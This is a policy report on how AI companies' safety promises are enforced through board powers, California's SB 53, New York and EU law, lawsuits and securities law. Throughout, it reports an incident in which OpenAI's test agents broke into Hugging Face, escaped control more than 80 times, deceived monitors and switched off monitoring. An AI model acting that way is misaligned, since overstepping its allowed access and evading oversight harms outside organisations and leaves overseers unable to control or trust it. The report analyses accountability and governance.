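The terms OpenAI accepted in its 2025 restructuring go further in one respect, because people outside the company can hold it to them. They appear in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general and a statement from Delaware's. Under the terms, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees both the development and release of models, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission for the company. California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

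Several of the terms are meant to make the committee independent. Its chair must not sit on the company's board, only the nonprofit's, but can observe the company's board meetings. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's, so OpenAI had to add a second by late October 2026. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

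Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring as a loss for the public, rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms in September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three, including the duties to consider only the mission in safety decisions and to provide resources. The other four were unresolved or only partly met. Even campaigners who study these agreements closely could confirm compliance with only five terms, so for now the public depends on the attorneys general to check the rest.

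### Did the committee use its powers in July 2026?

The critics focus on the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Its monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. The campaign argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and asks whether anyone told the committee about these warnings.

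OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it hasn't been publicly established what the committee knew beforehand. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger or wasn't willing to act. If nobody told it, its power to approve decisions had no effect, because staff were making those decisions without it. The second explanation is more plausible because the committee is part-time and has no known staff of its own, and it would put more of the blame on management.

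Kolter described two releases that the committee delayed, and its requests for more information have held up others. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee has a natural chance to step in before a release, when executives need a decision, but not when an engineer restarts a test. Only the unpublished contract would show whether restarting such a test counts as a "safety and security" action that needs the committee's approval.

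Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company, testified in the trial between Musk and Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't take the nonprofit's oversight role seriously. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so his remark may not show that much.

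### What Paul Christiano's appointment changes

Christiano joined the committee in September, two months after the tests resumed. He led alignment research on language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, so he is much better placed than most directors to notice when a technical report leaves something out. After his public warnings about the industry, he would also find it awkward to approve a reckless decision quietly.

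Christiano's appointment did not change the committee's formal powers. He still needs somebody to tell him when a test has gone wrong, and he could be outvoted. If he disagrees with the other members, the public may not find out unless he resigns, and then the committee would lose the expertise that made his appointment valuable. His links with METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models, could help him understand its findings, but they are also a reason for OpenAI to explain how it handles any conflict of interest.

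OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the attorneys general require, could show whether the committee has become stronger. The company could state how many people work for the committee, which incidents staff must report to it and how quickly, and when the committee has asked for a change. The most informative entry would be a case in which the committee stopped a test or training run on a model that OpenAI wasn't yet planning to release.

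## Checking whether the law enforces what executives say

Company rules and board powers work only if people in or close to the company choose to use them. Prosecutors, regulators and judges enforce the law from outside the company, and the law can apply to an executive's promise in two ways. A statute can impose a duty on the company whatever its executives say, or the statement itself can create liability if it misled customers or investors.

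Suppose a chief executive promises that outside experts will test every model for 30 days. If a statute required such tests, the company would have to allow them even if the executive had never mentioned them. Without the statute, the company could usually drop the promise lawfully. But it would be at legal risk if it falsely claimed that the tests had happened, or if it had never meant to allow them.

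### What SB 53 requires in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each of these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject, so a statement that it "may consult" outside experts would be hard to violate. If it promises 30 days of outside testing and allows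 only five, the state can penalise it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law's ban on false statements matters most for judging executives. A company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large companies also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so a chief executive who speaks for the company in an interview could probably break it.

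"Catastrophic risk" here covers only certain kinds of incident, such as an autonomous cyberattack or expert help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A lie about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would fall outside that definition. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith, but only if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

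The ban also gives some legal force to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company can otherwise break without penalty. If OpenAI broke a promise in the framework but claimed to have kept it, the claim could be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill. The bluffing company in the earlier example gained $100 million from being believed and stood to lose $400 million if exposed. With a 20% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine would raise its expected loss only from $80 million to $80.2 million, so it would still bluff.

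### Who can report a danger

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against some employees ("covered employees") for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

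Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic until his last week there, so he probably wouldn't have qualified before that week. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous practice may be legal.

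SB 53 also protects only what employees tell certain people, who don't include outside evaluators or journalists. It therefore doesn't protect what Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, told the evaluator METR, even if all of it was true. It might protect his warning about monitoring OpenAI's agents if he was a covered employee, gave the warning to a manager and had good reason to think it concerned a catastrophic risk.

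### The incident that SB 53 didn't cover

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries without company names, so the public may not learn which company had an incident.

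When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

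In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would address what went wrong in July, and it is a real change of position, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. But the request is only modest evidence of commitment, because OpenAI had already promised to improve its own monitoring and the amendment would make its rivals pay for the same monitoring.

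*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the idea behind SB 53, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own protections but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November California published proposals for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

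### New York, Illinois and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois went further in 2026 with the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

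The European Union's AI Act sets duties that don't depend on what a company chose to write in its framework. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

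| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027, on the timetable announced at signing | Duties since August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
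| Rule on false statements | Bans misleading the public about catastrophic risk | State can sue over false statements | Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

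Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Its maximum fine is large enough to deter a bluff. At 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. Adding a 20% chance of that fine to the earlier example would raise the expected loss from $80 million to $380 million, well above the $100 million gain. But the European rule on misleading information covers only what a company tells the Commission when asked, so a false boast in an interview wouldn't break it.

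The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they are meeting these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and share it with the Commission. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company outside the code still has the same duties and must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

The Act also has a gap, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers such tests, though the argument is weaker for any model it already sells in Europe.

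News of delays to the Act can also mislead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Those rules cover uses such as screening job applicants. The Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

### Attempts to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its future depends partly on the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed in letters to congressional leaders. The proposal failed that July, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

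The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). Colorado's law is different from California's SB 53, so a ruling against it wouldn't automatically affect SB 53, but a broad ruling could encourage similar challenges. Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows that a federal safety law could also override state laws. An assessor who relies on a state law should therefore check its status each time Congress passes an AI bill.

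### California's case against OpenAI

The second route doesn't need a law about AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind, and Bonta sued OpenAI under it on 16 November 2026. He had announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

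To show that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state must prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to lie or that any particular person believed it. According to CBS News, the main assurances in dispute are that OpenAI tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI was "in truth" developing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack outsiders. He also points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring.

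"Constant" is easier to test than "strict," because people can disagree about how tight a control must be to count as strict. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on the hacking tests. The outcome may depend on exactly what OpenAI said, when, and about which tests. If OpenAI was describing its procedure for another set of models, the statement could have been accurate.

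OpenAI may also argue that it was taking part in a public debate rather than advertising a product. Nike made this argument after an activist accused it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that a company's factual claims about its own operations can count as commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. Nike settled the following year, before any court decided whether its claims were false.

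Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers many people. This claim concerns what OpenAI did, so it could succeed even if all of the company's public statements were true. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when agents escaped OpenAI's control, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and it doesn't mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

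The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation. The maximum fine under SB 53 is 400 times as large, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

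The order and the loss of profits could matter more. In the bluffing example, if the company also had to give back its $100 million gain, its expected loss would be 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, which cancels the benefit of bluffing.

OpenAI replied that it has published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These steps could influence a court's orders about OpenAI's future conduct, but they don't rebut the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents. No court has ruled on either claim.

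Executives can face such claims personally. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026 and named Sam Altman as a defendant, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California named only OpenAI's nonprofit and company as defendants, though it can add others.

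### The lawsuit that quotes executives' warnings

Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

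The nonprofits use executives' warnings as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their work is. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They also cite a filing in which Anthropic told investors, two days before the lawsuit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

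The warnings make it hard for the companies to claim that the danger was unforeseeable, but they are weaker evidence that building the next model is illegal. Amodei's 25% is a forecast about AI's future in general, and he could believe it and still think that Anthropic's work reduces the risk. The ban would also require a judge to decide whether one model is more capable than another, which is difficult when a model improves at coding but gets worse at something else.

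The nonprofits face another obstacle that the attorney general doesn't. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the companies' conduct, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted a similar argument, so the groups have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

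### What changes when a company sells shares

American securities law protects people who buy shares. It has mattered more for AI since SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, but its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers private sales by companies such as OpenAI. Investors who sue under this rule must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them to lose money. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company knew a statement was false if it appeared in the formal documents of a share offering.

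Courts disregard vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on a health insurer's general statements about its integrity and commitment to following the rules, even though regulators had found serious failures.

Suppose an AI company gives outside experts five days to test each model. Its chief executive says, "Safety comes first in everything we do, and outside experts tested every model we released this year for at least 30 days." An investor who sued over the claim that safety comes first would probably lose, since nobody can measure that. The claim about 30 days of testing is false, and the company's own records would prove it. The investor would still have to show that the length of testing was material, for instance because customers had made 30 days of testing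 a condition of buying.

BP made a specific claim of this kind after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. It told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, when it had evidence that the flow could be much larger. In 2012 it agreed to pay $525 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

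Promises about the future get extra protection. Under a 1995 law, a listed company isn't liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. "We will give outside experts 30 days next year" would usually qualify. The law doesn't protect statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering, though clear warnings can still help the company in court.

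This exception could matter for Amodei. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Even if a court treated the message as part of the offering, an investor would struggle to prove it false, because Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that Anthropic had already decided to release a model regardless of its test results.

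Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to warnings, including of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors who read this can't easily complain later that the company hid the danger. However, in a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic warns that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, but it had already publicly disclosed such break-ins in July, so it would be hard to argue that the company had concealed them.

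Securities law is a poor substitute for safety law because it compensates investors, not the public. If a company breaks a safety promise to launch a model early and its share price rises, its shareholders have no loss to sue over, however much danger the launch created.

### The mechanisms compared

The table compares the usual legal position for each kind of promise. A promise can move from one row to another, for instance when a company puts an executive's pledge into its policy.

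| Mechanism | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken promise | The executive, morally; the company too if the statement deceives people | Journalists and researchers; prosecutors or investors if it was deceptive | Lost reputation; fines, damages or a court order for deception | In one post |
| Company policy | Executives and staff | Mostly the company | Internal discipline; a fine if a statute makes the policy binding | Days or weeks |
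| Board power | Executives | Directors | Directors can block a decision or dismiss the chief executive | At one meeting, unless a charter or outside agreement protects it |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies that signed | Often nobody in particular | Bad publicity | As soon as a company withdraws |
| Statute | Every company that meets its definition | A regulator or attorney general | Fines, and sometimes orders to change or withdraw a product | Usually months or years |

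An assessor can rely on a promise for longer when the arrangement behind it is slow to change. A statute is slow to pass and to repeal, while a signatory could leave the White House accord overnight. Board powers vary more than any other row in the table. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders therefore can't vote out the board, whether it puts safety before profit or profit before safety.

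### Does liability teach executives to say less?

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. In interviews and blog posts, the safest course is often to say nothing. A reply argued that penalizing false statements does more good than harm if the law also forces companies to disclose detailed information about the risk.

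Some evidence supports the objection. OpenAI has two frameworks, and it promises less outside checking in the one that SB 53 makes binding. Anthropic said in the autumn that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research had gone to safety work during a sample week in July. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Both companies were less specific in the document that carried more legal risk, though they may have had other reasons.

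Executives are still issuing warnings, however. Altman and Amodei made some of their starkest statements in the autumn of 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. The nonprofits' lawsuit is a bigger threat to candour, because it uses warnings that the executives presumably believe. If it succeeds, lawyers may tell executives not to voice their fears, and the public would lose useful information. Courts could limit this effect by relying mainly on what companies did and on their internal test results.

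Little would be lost if executives stopped giving false assurances, and the remaining ones would become more credible. But executives may replace specific claims with puffery, vague promotional talk that carries almost no legal risk. Deception law can't prevent this by itself. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company's silence is fraud under Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

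Legislators can deal with the problem by requiring companies to disclose particular facts, as SB 53 already does in part. When a large company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It risks a fine if it lies about any of these. Legislators could leave even less room for vagueness by also requiring the company to state how many days the evaluators had and what it wouldn't show them.

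### When a statement moves faster than the law

California's legislature began considering SB 53 in January 2025, and the law took effect almost a year later. Companies can act much faster. Amodei and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators 53 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and METR was inside Anthropic within 86 days. California took 118 days to sue, and a judgment could be years away.

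In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks, but said it shouldn't replace legislation.

Voluntary promises can also give legislators a model for laws, as safety frameworks did. In SB 53, the legislature noted that such frameworks were already standard practice among major developers, but that some developers reported inconsistently or in too little detail. The law made the frameworks compulsory for large companies, including any that would not have adopted them voluntarily.

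Outside evaluation may also become a legal requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that bar AI auditors from auditing a company if a financial or business interest could impair their objectivity. The laws don't require AI companies to be audited, although an audit can reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies. If California required this, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer end outside scrutiny by letting a contract expire.
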